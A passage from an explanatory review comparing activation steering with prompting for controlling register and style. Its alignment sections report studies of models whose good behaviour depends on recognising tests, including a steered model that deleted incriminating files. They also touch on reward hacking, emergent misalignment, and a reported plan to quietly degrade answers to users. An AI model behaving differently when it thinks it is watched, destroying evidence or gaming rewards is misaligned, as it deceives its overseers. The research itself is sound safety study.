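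Even the best constant vector can approximate an instruction's effect poorly. In the German question *Können Sie mir bitte helfen?* ("Can you please help me?"), a formal instruction might shift the activations by 3 units where the model chooses *Können* over *Kannst*, and by nothing at the other four words. The average shift would be 0.6, which reduces the total squared error only from 9 to 7.2 and may be too weak to change the verb. Raising the shift to 3 would fix the verb, but would also change the activations at the other four words, where the instruction had no effect. Real instructions are not this uneven, but the example shows how a vector can be too weak at some words and too strong at others.

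Mazzawi and colleagues therefore used a fixed matrix alongside the vector in each layer. Without instructions, the edited model matched the prompted one at adding and multiplying numbers. It translated single French words correctly 93% of the time, compared with 97% for the prompted model, but named only 48% of capital cities correctly, compared with 79%. It isn't clear why the edited model did so much worse on capitals than on arithmetic.

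Their test closest to style was rewriting toxic comments politely. The edited model's output was toxic 6.2% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the prompted model, but it was less similar in meaning to human rewrites (62.2 against 68.1). So an edit with far more capacity than a steering vector reproduced the change in tone but lost some of the content.

### Probes trained on prompted activations

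The most direct evidence on style comes from the study of translators' style. Scalena and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma models' activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the coming translation would look human. Every prompt contained 20 example translations, so the probes could not rely on the number of examples. Half the prompts used a human translator's work and half used the model's own translations. The probe on the best layer of the 2-billion-parameter model was about 95% accurate.

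Scalena and colleagues then applied these probes to models steered with SAE features, without examples in the prompts. The table shows how often the probes classified the steered activations as human style.

| Outcome of steering | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Translation changed from machine style to human style | 94% | 93% |
| Translation stayed in machine style | 7% | 12% |
| Translation already looked human | 72% | 68% |

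A probe trained without any steered activations could predict whether steering would work. Scalena and colleagues take this as a sign that steering and examples in the prompt work through similar mechanisms.

Some of the similarity is by design, because the researchers took the SAE features and their target values from prompts with examples, at the same layer and token where the probe reads. The probe would therefore be expected to classify the steered activations as prompted. But the design doesn't explain the gap between 94% and 7%, because the failures were steered in the same way. Something about the passage, or how far its features had to move, determined both the probe's result and how the translation came out.

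### Similar activations and different mechanisms

Detecting a property in an activation doesn't mean that later layers use it, as the AxBench results for linear probes showed. Scalena and colleagues did not trace how later layers turn the activation into a translation, so the probe results don't establish whether steering and examples share a mechanism.

Different steering vectors can also produce similar activations. Heyman and Vandeputte compared two versions of their method that steer at all layers, one with constant strength and one with varying strength. The two versions' vectors at a given layer had little in common, although both versions produced activations close to those the prompt produces. The researchers warn against reading such vectors as a description of what the prompt does at that layer.

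Even instructions and examples, two kinds of prompt, may not share a mechanism. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compares them using function vectors. A function vector is the average output, over many prompts for one task, of the attention heads that matter most for that task, where attention heads are the units that carry information between tokens. Function vectors were always less accurate when the heads were found with one kind of prompt and the activations recorded with the other than when both came from the same kind. Instructions also relied partly on heads that play only a small role with examples. Whether steering works like prompting may therefore depend on whether the prompt uses instructions or examples.

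Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found a clear case of different activations producing the same behaviour. They gave a Llama model ten English–Spanish word pairs with the answers shuffled, so that "dog" might come with *gato* ("cat"), and added a function vector for translation at the last token. They ran a similar test on Qwen with the past tense. For comparison, they copied the activations from a correctly paired prompt into the chosen layer and all later ones. The function vector achieved 82% of the effect of this copying in Llama and 54% in Qwen.

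The function vectors were 26 times as long as the typical activation difference between the correct and shuffled prompts in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. Scaled down to the length of that difference, they had less than 2% of the reference effect. Copying in the correct prompt's activation at that one layer also had almost no effect. In Qwen, other directions of the same length, including the vector for a different task, worked at least as well as the right vector. So the function vectors did not work by recreating what a good prompt does at that layer. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and changed activations only at the prompt's last token. Constant steering for style acts on every token and may need a smaller vector at each.

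They also gave an example of stronger evidence. They trained a model to track a state as it changed step by step, then edited the activation for the current state. In the two versions of the task, the model applied the next step to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, and when they changed the next step, the result changed to match. A comparable test for register would use one formality vector in many situations. If the vector changes the model's representation of how formal the situation is, a German letter should get *Sie* and a formal greeting and closing. If it only makes *Sie* more likely, the rest of the letter should stay casual.

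*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the same activation as a steered model. There are only countably many prompts, so they can produce only countably many points in a continuous activation space, and adding a vector almost never moves one of these points exactly onto another. The proof applies equally to a tiny, harmless vector, and it doesn't limit how close a prompt can come to the steered activation or how similar the resulting texts can be. The paper's experiments are more informative about steering in practice. In three models, they found large gaps between steered activations and those from prompts with many examples.

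### What this implies for register

The token-by-token measurements suggest that a constant vector should work best when a prompt would push activations in the same direction throughout the text. This fits the results in SteerEval, where difference-in-means steering nearly matched an instruction on broad targets but failed on exact wording. The model has many chances to express a general tone, and later layers can partly correct an uneven push, but neither advantage applies to a phrase that has to appear once in the right place.

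By the same reasoning, a vector should produce a warm or casual tone more easily than a register whose rules apply only to parts of a text. An editor may want a formal letter that keeps its quotations in slang, or a translation in which two characters switch from *Sie* to *du* halfway through. A prompt can state the condition, and the model can use attention to apply it at the relevant words. A constant vector would push the quotations towards formality too. Varying its strength could help if the activation at each word shows whether the word belongs to a quotation, but someone would have to train the vector on such cases.

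None of these experiments measured what an instruction about formality does at each token. Researchers could start with German, running formal translations through a model with and without the instruction and measuring how much of the difference in activations falls just before pronouns and verbs. If most of it does, a vector that acts only there should control *Sie* and *du* with less damage to the other words. If the difference is spread evenly over the sentence, constant steering already imitates the prompt reasonably well, and varying its strength would add little.

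## Reliability, side effects, cost and combined use

A constant vector can be too strong at one word and too weak at the next, and its effect also varies between inputs. An average score hides this variation. If steering makes 70 replies more casual and 30 more formal, the average still shows a casual shift, but the company sending the replies would get complaints about the 30 that became more formal.

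### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this variation on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's opinions and personality. They steered two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, with difference-in-means vectors. For each question they computed

m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

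A logit is the model's raw score for a token before conversion to a probability. The measure m is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the alternative, so it is positive when the model prefers the first. Researchers measured m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line for each question. In several sets, almost half the questions had negative slopes, which means that the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on them.

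The layout of the questions explained part of the variation. Some behaviours were easier to steer when the matching answer was B, and others when it was A, although Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, which should have kept the vector from favouring either.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran a similar test on 36 sets with the same Llama model. Their vectors lowered m for about a third of the questions. The share ranged from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst, and 50% is roughly the share expected from a vector unrelated to the behaviour.

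These counts include very small changes. If m falls from 3.0 to 2.9, the question counts as a failure, although the probability of the desired answer drops only from 95.3% to 94.8%. The counts also cover only vectors, so they don't show whether instructions are more consistent.

Braun and colleagues found that a steering vector works more reliably when the differences between paired examples point in similar directions. Suppose two pairs give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average, (2, 0), is close to both. If the differences are instead (3, 1) and (−2, 1), the average is (0.5, 1), which is at right angles to the second. Developers can check how similar the directions are before they generate any text.

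Steering was also more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples separated cleanly along the vector. This need not conflict with AxBench, where excellent detectors steered badly, because AxBench compared methods, whereas Braun and colleagues compared behaviours using one method. Separation may therefore help a developer choose which behaviours to steer, but not which method to use. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a longer account of the same experiments, concludes that a single direction is too simple for some behaviours. Formality could be one of them if some training pairs differ in pronouns and others in vocabulary.

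Braun and colleagues found that steering vectors made from 5 to 30 examples varied widely depending on which examples were chosen, while vectors made from 200 to 500 were nearly identical. This is a concern for author styles, where researchers may have only 3 or 20 texts. Averaging over every token of a long passage may give steadier results than the method Braun and colleagues used, which took one token per question.

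Yang and colleagues measured the same sensitivity on Gemma-2-2B by drawing five different sets of 24 examples for each concept. Difference in means raised the AxBench-style score by only 0.03 on average, with a typical standard deviation between sets of 0.04. LoRA raised it by 0.39 (standard deviation 0.10), and prompt imitation at all layers raised it by 0.63 (standard deviation 0.12). The written prompt raised it by 0.79, with no variation between sets because it used no training examples. Scores for a few-shot prompt would vary with the examples chosen, and scores for an instruction might vary with who wrote it.

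### Where the vector comes from

Researchers can also choose which texts and tokens to read the activations from, though papers often treat this choice as a detail of the set-up. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this choice matters on three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The targets were topics, refusals, nonsensical answers, and styles such as flattering or emoji-heavy writing. The model read a request for the target behaviour, an answer that showed it, or both. The table gives the average share of outputs that showed the target and stayed readable.

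| Text the model reads | Activation at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Request and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source had more than twice the success rate of the worst, even though the worst consisted entirely of text in the target style. In Ye and colleagues' explanation, the activation just before an answer reflects what the model is about to write. After the answer, it mostly reflects what the model has already written, which is less useful for making the model write that way again.

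In writing with a consistent style, these two states overlap, because each casual sentence also leads into the next. The choice of source may therefore matter less for register than the averages suggest. However, Ye and colleagues say the worst source resembles the averages over finished text that Konen and colleagues used for style, so some early style experiments may have underestimated how well steering works.

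The results seem to contradict Braun and colleagues, who found that vectors from seven kinds of prompt performed about equally well, even when they pointed in quite different directions. But their seven sources had more in common than the six in the table. Braun and colleagues always read a single token where the model gives its answer, always subtracted a contrasting example, and tested on multiple-choice questions.

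Ye and colleagues also propose a better method. The model reads an instruction, three examples, a new question and the start of a reply that stops just before the target behaviour would appear. The researchers take the resulting activation and subtract the one produced by the same question and unfinished reply alone. Compared with an ordinary contrast, this method with simple averaging raised success from 0.60 to 0.86 on Gemma, from 0.35 to 0.55 on Llama, and from 0.58 to 0.73 on Qwen.

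These scores are optimistic because each is the best result from a search over layers and strengths. When Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions, vectors taken from the last token of the request still beat vectors averaged over answers. The improved vector essentially captures what an instruction and examples add to the activations, so a developer hoping to replace prompts needs a good prompt to make the vector, and could simply use that prompt.

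### Effects on other abilities and traits

Yang and colleagues checked for eleven side effects, including losses of factual knowledge, mathematical ability, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. On Gemma-2-9B, prompt imitation at all layers raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, while the eleven measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range. To test whether weighting the measures equally favoured prompting, they tried a million random weightings. In more than 99% of them, no method beat the prompt on both effect and side effects. The share was still 92% when a few measures got most of the weight.

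The next table shows some side effects on the same model for concepts that are not about code or mathematics. Ratings run from 0 to 2, and a negative loss is an improvement. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
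| One-line instruction | 1.45 | −0.03 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Full fine-tuning (15 concepts) | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Prompt imitation, all layers | 1.41 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| RePS | 1.39 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

Prompts and fine-tuning have side effects too. The one-line instruction reduced relevance more than LoRA or difference in means did, though it required the model to mention the concept even where this made no sense. An instruction to write formally should reduce relevance less.

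Most methods did more damage outside English. With difference in means, the loss of relevance rose from 0.38 to 0.67. On the 2B model, its loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58, while the loss with the written prompt stayed below 0.02. A company that builds a politeness vector from English emails should therefore test it separately in each language, even if the tone changes as intended.

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models to stop refusing harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, then measured other behaviours that users might not think to check. Social behaviours, such as avoiding flattery, worsened by up to 76%, and accuracy on simple moral questions fell by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right in one model and up to 28% to the left in another.

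Reasoning changed by less than 2%. One reason may be that Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering was often more effective, but its side effects often more than doubled.

Removing refusals is a drastic intervention, so the largest of these figures probably don't apply to a formality vector. The opposite political shifts are more broadly relevant, because they mean a test on one model may not predict the side effects on another. A formality vector could make a model more deferential and so more inclined to agree with users. A prompt asking for deference could do the same, so a fair test would check both.

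Siu and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety weakened a model's safeguards against toxic output, its fairness or its overall safety. Their benchmark compares only steering methods, so it can't show whether a LoRA adapter for formality would do more or less damage than a steering vector.

### Weaker, smaller and conditional edits

One way to limit damage is to reduce the steering strength as the text grows. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used

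αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

where t counts the tokens written so far. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength falls to 50 at t = 2 and to 3.2 at t = 8. At a high constant strength, a small model had just repeated "Since Since Since".

Steering with an SAE feature whose strength decayed raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 22.4% to 52.2%. But adding the single word "to" to the prompt gave 51.6%, and eight worked examples gave 69.7%. The vector mainly helped the model start its answer well, which one word could also do. A decaying vector for casual English might likewise do little more than a casual opening would, and the mathematics results don't show that the tone would last through a long reply.

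Xie also found formatting tasks where steering beat an instruction. A difference-in-means vector at constant strength made the chat version of Gemma write entirely in lowercase 95.6% of the time, compared with 80% for the instruction. For uppercase, steering with an SAE feature succeeded 81.6% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the instruction and 65.5% for a difference-in-means vector. The lowercase result is encouraging for steering because casual messages are often written in lowercase, but lowercase is a much simpler target than a casual tone.

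Another remedy is to change fewer activation entries. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, edited at most 100, choosing those that most consistently separated good answers from bad ones, and multiplied each by a factor instead of adding a constant. On Gemma-2-9B, average accuracy on five reasoning and mathematics tests rose from 78.2% to 84.0%, compared with 82.1% for the best earlier steering method.

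The improvement did not carry over when Yang and colleagues used this method to bring concepts into text: the concept rating did not rise on either model. They edited only ten entries, so editing more might have helped. Alternatively, a few entries may be enough to favour "yes" over "no" but not to change the wording of a whole text. Controlling register is probably closer to changing the wording of a whole text.

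Conditional steering applies the vector only when the prompt's activations resemble a stored pattern. Siu and colleagues found that it removed refusals as effectively as unfiltered steering, with side effects close to those of filtered steering. It worked less well for bias because the test questions looked too much like ordinary requests, so the vector was applied at the wrong times. A condition such as "the user is writing a business letter" may be easier to detect, but a developer could also put it in the prompt.

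### Steering strength as a dial

Steering strength is a continuous setting, but the same strength can affect different inputs differently. Tan and colleagues measured slopes that differed between questions and were sometimes negative. A strength that makes an average email slightly more formal may leave one email unchanged and make another stiff. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that human readers perceive stronger steering as stronger emotion, so adjusting the strength is useful for shifting an average. Higher strengths also tend to do more damage, both in the tests by Yang and colleagues and in earlier research that *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes.

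The strength of prompting and LoRA can also be adjusted. A prompt can specify "slightly formal" or "very formal" text, or include an example of each level. With LoRA, a developer can multiply the added matrix BA by a number between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues tested prompts and LoRA at only one strength, so their curves show how the effect of steering changes with its strength, but not whether steering controls degree better than graded prompts or scaled LoRA.

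### A cost example

Suppose a company wants its support bot to write more casually. It could use a 20-token instruction, five example replies of 60 tokens each, a difference-in-means vector or a LoRA adapter. The number of training texts below and LoRA's 24 passes over them come from Yang and colleagues. The vector also needs tuning, which here means testing 14 strengths at each of five layers, with ten trial replies per setting.

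| Method | Texts to write | One-off work | Tokens added to each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0 | Choose the wording | 20 |
| 5 examples | 5 | Choose the examples | 300 |
| Difference in means | 144 | Read 144 texts, write 700 trial replies | 0 |
| LoRA | 72 | 1,728 training passes | 0 |

If each training text has 150 tokens and each trial reply 128, the company has to generate 111,200 tokens for the vector and have the model read 21,600. If generating a token costs five times as much as reading one, the total cost equals that of reading 577,600 tokens, and the trial replies account for more than three quarters of it.

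The vector would recover its cost after about 29,000 requests if it replaced the instruction, or about 1,900 if it replaced the five examples. A server can store its computations for a fixed prompt and reuse them. If this makes the prompt's tokens ten times cheaper, the figures rise to about 289,000 and 19,000 requests. These estimates leave out staff time and the cost of judging the trial replies.

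A busy service would reach any of these numbers. But if a typical request already has 1,000 tokens, the instruction adds only 2% to the input, so removing it saves little. There is more to save by replacing a long list of examples, which takes up space in the model's context even when the server stores it.

Avoiding retraining saves only some of the compute. If a training pass takes three times as much compute as reading the same text, training the LoRA in this example takes as much as reading about 832,000 tokens, before any search for good settings. That is about 1.4 times the compute needed for the vector. Both are small files that a developer can swap without replacing the main model. The vector has a clearer advantage when examples are scarce. Yang and colleagues found that difference in means kept more of its effect with few examples than LoRA did, though its effect was smaller to begin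 with.

Limited access to a model can rule out steering regardless of cost. Steering needs software that can edit activations while the model generates text, so it normally requires open weights or the cooperation of the company that runs the model. A prompt works with any chat model. SAE steering also needs a dictionary trained for the specific model, and Feng and colleagues note that these exist for only a few model families.

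### Long conversations

A vector added at every token can't fade from the model's attention as an early instruction might. Persistence is therefore a plausible advantage of steering, but the experiments described here are too short to test it. Yang and colleagues scored replies of at most 128 tokens for style-like qualities, and Ye and colleagues say they did not test long texts or conversations with several turns.

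Tan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They applied steering vectors while the user's message asked for the opposite behaviour, a situation similar to a customer who keeps writing slang to a bot that should stay formal. Vectors that worked well with plain prompts usually kept working, but less well on average, especially on Qwen.

A proper test would run the same 50-turn conversation with a vector, a LoRA adapter, an instruction given once and an instruction repeated before every reply. The repeated instruction is the important comparison, because it is easy to add and may remove the problem. The test should also check whether side effects build up, since the steered model's earlier replies stay in its context. A vector that makes each reply slightly too casual could make later replies even more casual.

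### Using a prompt and a vector together

Developers can combine a steering vector with a prompt. Panickssery and colleagues found that the combination beat either method alone for corrigibility but not for refusal. A vector seems most likely to help where the prompt falls short, as it did for Gemma's redundant writing in SteerEval. If the text is already formal, a vector can add little formality and can still reduce fluency, as it did with Mistral.

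Combining a prompt with a steering vector could also reduce side effects. If the prompt produces most of the change in style, a weak vector may be enough, and weak vectors usually do less damage. Yang and colleagues found that steering at some low strengths slightly improved scores on unrelated tests, though this depended on the vector's direction.

A steering vector should be made with the prompt it will be used with. Tan and colleagues made vectors with a plain prompt, then applied them with instructions added to encourage or discourage the behaviour. The vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with both prompts. A casual-tone vector made with a plain prompt may therefore work less well with a system prompt that describes a cautious bank adviser. The bank could instead record the activations with that system prompt, specify in the prompt who gets *du* and who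 gets *Sie*, and use a weak vector to make the rest of the wording warmer.

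## What the comparison means for alignment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Its targets, such as honesty, are harder to define than a casual tone. The results on register are still relevant to whether steering could help with alignment, but people can draw opposite conclusions from them.

### From register to harder targets

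A sceptic could argue that steering seems unlikely to work well for honesty because it struggles with register, which is an easier target. Register is easy to name and, in German, to count, yet a written instruction usually matches or beats a steering vector at controlling it. No program can count honesty, and a developer who steers towards it has less reliable examples for building the vector and no trustworthy score for choosing its strength. *On representation steering*, a blog post on methods published since AxBench, describes them as promising but not as breakthroughs.

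The argument is incomplete, because prompting should also get worse as targets get harder, and the comparison depends on which method declines faster. The prompt "Write casually" works because the model understands the request and complies. If a model misleads its users, we can't count on it to comply with an instruction to be honest. A steering vector changes the model's activations whether or not the model would have followed an instruction.

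Some traits are hard to put into words, but this favours steering less than it seems to. Difference in means needs texts or prompts that already bring out the trait, so whoever builds the vector must be able to recognise it. Examples can replace a description, but a few-shot prompt can use the same examples, as one did for literary translators' styles.

Their point about compliance has better support. When users told a model to ignore its system prompt, a vector trained by Wu, Yu and colleagues enforced the rules much better than the system prompt did. But that test involved an uncooperative user. A model that resists its developers would be a harder case, since a vector made from its answers to prompts might not capture how it behaves when it isn't cooperating.

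Part of the disagreement comes from treating three uses of a vector v as one. Suppose v represents formality. A developer can add v to the activations to control the output, such as to make the model write a formal email. A researcher can add or subtract v to test whether what it represents affects the model's behaviour, such as whether the model complies more readily with formal requests. A monitoring program can compute the dot product h·v, without changing the activations, and flag conversations where it is high because they have turned formal. Comparing steering with prompting for style is directly relevant only to the first use, controlling output.

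### Persona vectors

In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent character traits such as sycophancy, hallucination (making up facts) and "evil". The method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A language model turns the description into system prompts, some asking for the trait and some for its opposite, and the model under study answers the same questions under both kinds. The persona vector is the model's mean activation under the prompts for the trait minus its mean activation under the prompts for the opposite. Subtracting this vector while the model writes should suppress the trait.

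The vector comes from prompts, so prompting is the obvious alternative. It easily beat single-layer difference-in-means vectors for these traits in Heyman and Vandeputte's tests. But those tests involved adding bad traits, and developers mostly want to remove them.

Developers can also use persona vectors during fine-tuning. In preventative steering, they add the vector for an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, while the model trains and stop adding it afterwards. A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose the training data reward a shift of 2 units along the vector. Gradient descent would normally change the weights until they produce that shift. If developers already add 2 units, changing the weights to produce the shift brings no further reward, and the shift disappears when they stop adding the vector. If they add 3 units, training may change the weights to produce a compensating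 shift of −1, in which case the finished model will show less of the trait than before training.

Chen and Arditi (2025) compared preventative steering with steering after training in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events later than its original training data, which raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Subtracting the hallucination vector after training, strongly enough to return hallucination to its old level, cut that accuracy to 37%. Preventative steering reduced hallucination by the same amount but kept accuracy at 79%. It also preserved the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, whereas steering after training lowered the score substantially. On harmless training data, preventative steering reduced sycophancy and hallucination below their original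 levels, to about zero, which fits the example with 3 units.

A stable MMLU score doesn't rule out other changes. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encourage sycophancy or hallucination, with and without preventative steering. The table shows how often the models fulfilled harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and the last column shows how much of the unwanted trait remained at the highest steering strength. Without steering, the trait scores were between 89% and 100%.

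| Model | Trait | Harmful requests fulfilled, no steering (%) | Harmful requests fulfilled, strength 3 (%) | Trait score, strength 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 8.2 | 11.9 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 20 | 14 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 48 | 48 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
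| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |

The hallucination vector changed the models' response to harmful requests much more than it changed hallucination. Tang and colleagues think the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals and that steering mostly counteracted this. The side effect was welcome here, but a developer who checked only hallucination and MMLU would have missed it. Sycophancy steering had smaller effects, which varied by benchmark. On the larger Qwen model, HarmBench results did not change, but compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%.

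The traits also persisted more than in Chen and Arditi's experiment, possibly because Chen and Arditi steered at every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered at only one. The training data also differed, and each of Tang and colleagues' results comes from a single run.

### A prompt that does the same job

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea as preventative steering, but uses a prompt instead of a steering vector. The training prompts include an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which the developer removes after training. Both methods supply the trait during training and withdraw it later, so the comparison between them is unusually direct.

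Samyani and colleagues (2026), in *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, compared a steering vector with an inoculation prompt on several tasks and found that the vector matched or beat the prompt overall. A small Gemma model trained on mathematics problems in which the user was always right became less sycophantic with the vector than with the prompt, with no loss of mathematical ability. In another task, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model learned to answer mathematics problems in a mix of Spanish, French and German, and the aim was to suppress or bring out one of the languages. The prompt was a strong baseline in this task because the researchers tried six versions and reported the best.

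The vector worked best for effects that are hard to produce with an instruction. The earlier example suggests that pushing against Spanish during training should leave the finished model using more Spanish. Subtracting the Spanish vector did this, but the instruction "never speak Spanish" left the model using less. Vectors for different languages could also be combined in chosen proportions. For example, the Spanish vector minus a tenth of the German one suppressed Spanish and left French and German about equally common.

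Another drawback of inoculation prompts is that the model may learn to show the trait whenever the instruction is present, so restoring the instruction can bring the trait back. Models trained with the vector usually had less of this problem, though the two methods were about even on a task involving reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what was intended).

Some of the other results are weaker. Two tasks concerned emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, makes a model misbehave more widely. Both methods eliminated it, but the rates without them were only 2.6% and 1.4%. A commenter on the post objected that the test had only eight questions, too few to support claims about such small differences. The commenter also noted that a sycophancy vector made from less closely related prompts did worse than the inoculation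 prompt, so the vector's advantage depends on how the researchers made it. Samyani and colleagues suggest that prompts may still be better for training frontier models.

The language results don't fit either side's argument very well. The sceptic should expect the prompt to win, since Spanish is at least as easy to name and measure as formality. The argument for steering doesn't explain the results either, because the task didn't depend on a trait that is hard to describe or a model that refused to comply. The vector's advantage came from using it during training, where an instruction has side effects of its own. Style researchers could try the same approach, for example by adding a formality vector while fine-tuning a support bot on accurate but stiff replies.

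### Social bias and a hidden safeguard

Anthropic reported an early test of steering for a social goal in October 2024. Its researchers adjusted 29 SAE features related to bias and political views in Claude 3 Sonnet, with steering factors from −20 to 20. MMLU accuracy held up reasonably well for all 29 features at factors between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range.

Even inside the range, the effects were hard to predict from the features' labels. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views changed the model's answers about immigration by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration itself changed them by only 3.9%. However, a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" reduced age bias by 17% without lowering accuracy on the bias test. The researchers had chosen features by the text that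 activated them, which they concluded is a poor guide to what a feature does when turned up. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* later made a similar distinction for AxBench.

In a preliminary comparison on abortion and immigration, prompting changed both the intended answers and unrelated ones about as much as steering with features did. This supports scepticism about steering, because prompting did not require a dictionary of 34 million features, but it also means that prompting has off-target effects too. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports comparable damage in a small model, Phi-3 Mini, which refused more harmless requests and did worse on factual recall and reasoning when steered.

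Steering also appeared briefly in plans for a commercial product. In June 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the original system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's description of the model's safety tests and safeguards. If a user asked for help building frontier language models, Anthropic planned to make the model less effective without telling the user, by "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". TheZvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company dropped the hidden version within 48 hours, after a strong negative reaction. The revised card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes a safeguard that switches such requests to an Opus model instead.

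This use of output control was unusual because its purpose was to reduce quality, which is normally a drawback of steering. The plan listed steering alongside prompts and fine-tuning without ranking them, so it isn't evidence that steering works better. The objections were to hiding the change, so they would also have applied to a secret prompt.

### Testing whether good behaviour depends on recognising a test

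Before releasing a model, developers put it in invented situations, such as one where it could delete evidence of its own misconduct. If the model recognises the situation as a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act in real use. Researchers can check whether this recognition affects its behaviour by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and watching what changes.

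Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from 2025, describes such an experiment with 100 invented scenarios. Without steering, the model said in more than 80% of the scenarios that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. The researchers steered against 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, such as one for "fake or suspicious content", and four came from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Steering against any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. The model misbehaved in 0% to 5% of scenarios with most of the vectors, and in 8% to 9% with the most effective. In one case it deleted incriminating files that it had firmly refused to delete without steering.

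Any strong steering might have disrupted the model's judgment, so the researchers also steered with ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced mentions of tests less than the chosen features did, and produced no misbehaviour. The control is less exact for the vectors made from contrasting prompts, because their lengths varied. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the most effective vector was one of these, made from a single pair of prompts.

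Google DeepMind treats the experiment as a model for useful interpretability research and concludes that the original tests measured the model's ability to recognise tests instead of its alignment. Anthropic draws a more cautious conclusion, which its data support. Even with the most effective vector, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than the unsteered Claude Sonnet 4, at about 11%. In a set of scenarios about financial crime, it never misbehaved with any of the vectors. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain some of the model's good behaviour, but how much depends on the scenario.

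A similar experiment on Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, gave less clear results. Anthropic used three vectors related to testing and five control vectors made from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. One testing vector, based on descriptions of an agent that behaves differently when observed, clearly reduced talk of tests and increased misbehaviour. But the controls changed misbehaviour by comparable or smaller amounts, so part of the increase may have come from steering with any vector, regardless of its content. The controls did not consistently change how often the model mentioned tests, so the evidence that the testing vector reduced those mentions is stronger.

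Five controls are few for this purpose, because a test vector no different from them would still have the largest effect in one out of six experiments. With 19 controls, this would happen in one out of 20.

The comparisons in which prompting beat steering have little bearing on these experiments. A prompt might make Claude misbehave far more often, but that wouldn't reveal why it behaves well by default. Telling Claude "this is not a test" also brings up the subject the researchers were trying to suppress. More realistic scenarios are a better alternative. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was least suspicious in scenarios based on real coding sessions, though two of three measures still showed more awareness of testing than in real use.

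Good style vectors would also be useful as controls in alignment research, because a causal test fails if the steering vector changes something else that affects behaviour. Anthropic cites earlier work suggesting that its "testing versus conversation" vector may also make the model friendlier and more conversational, and its own experiments supported this. The two prompts used to build the vector differ both in whether they describe a test and in how much they sound like an ordinary chat. A friendlier model might go along with harmful requests whether or not it recognises a test. Researchers could check this by steering with vectors for a warm tone and a casual register. If these increase misbehaviour as much as the testing vector does, the testing vector's effect is probably not due to test recognition.

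### Monitoring and the case against SAEs

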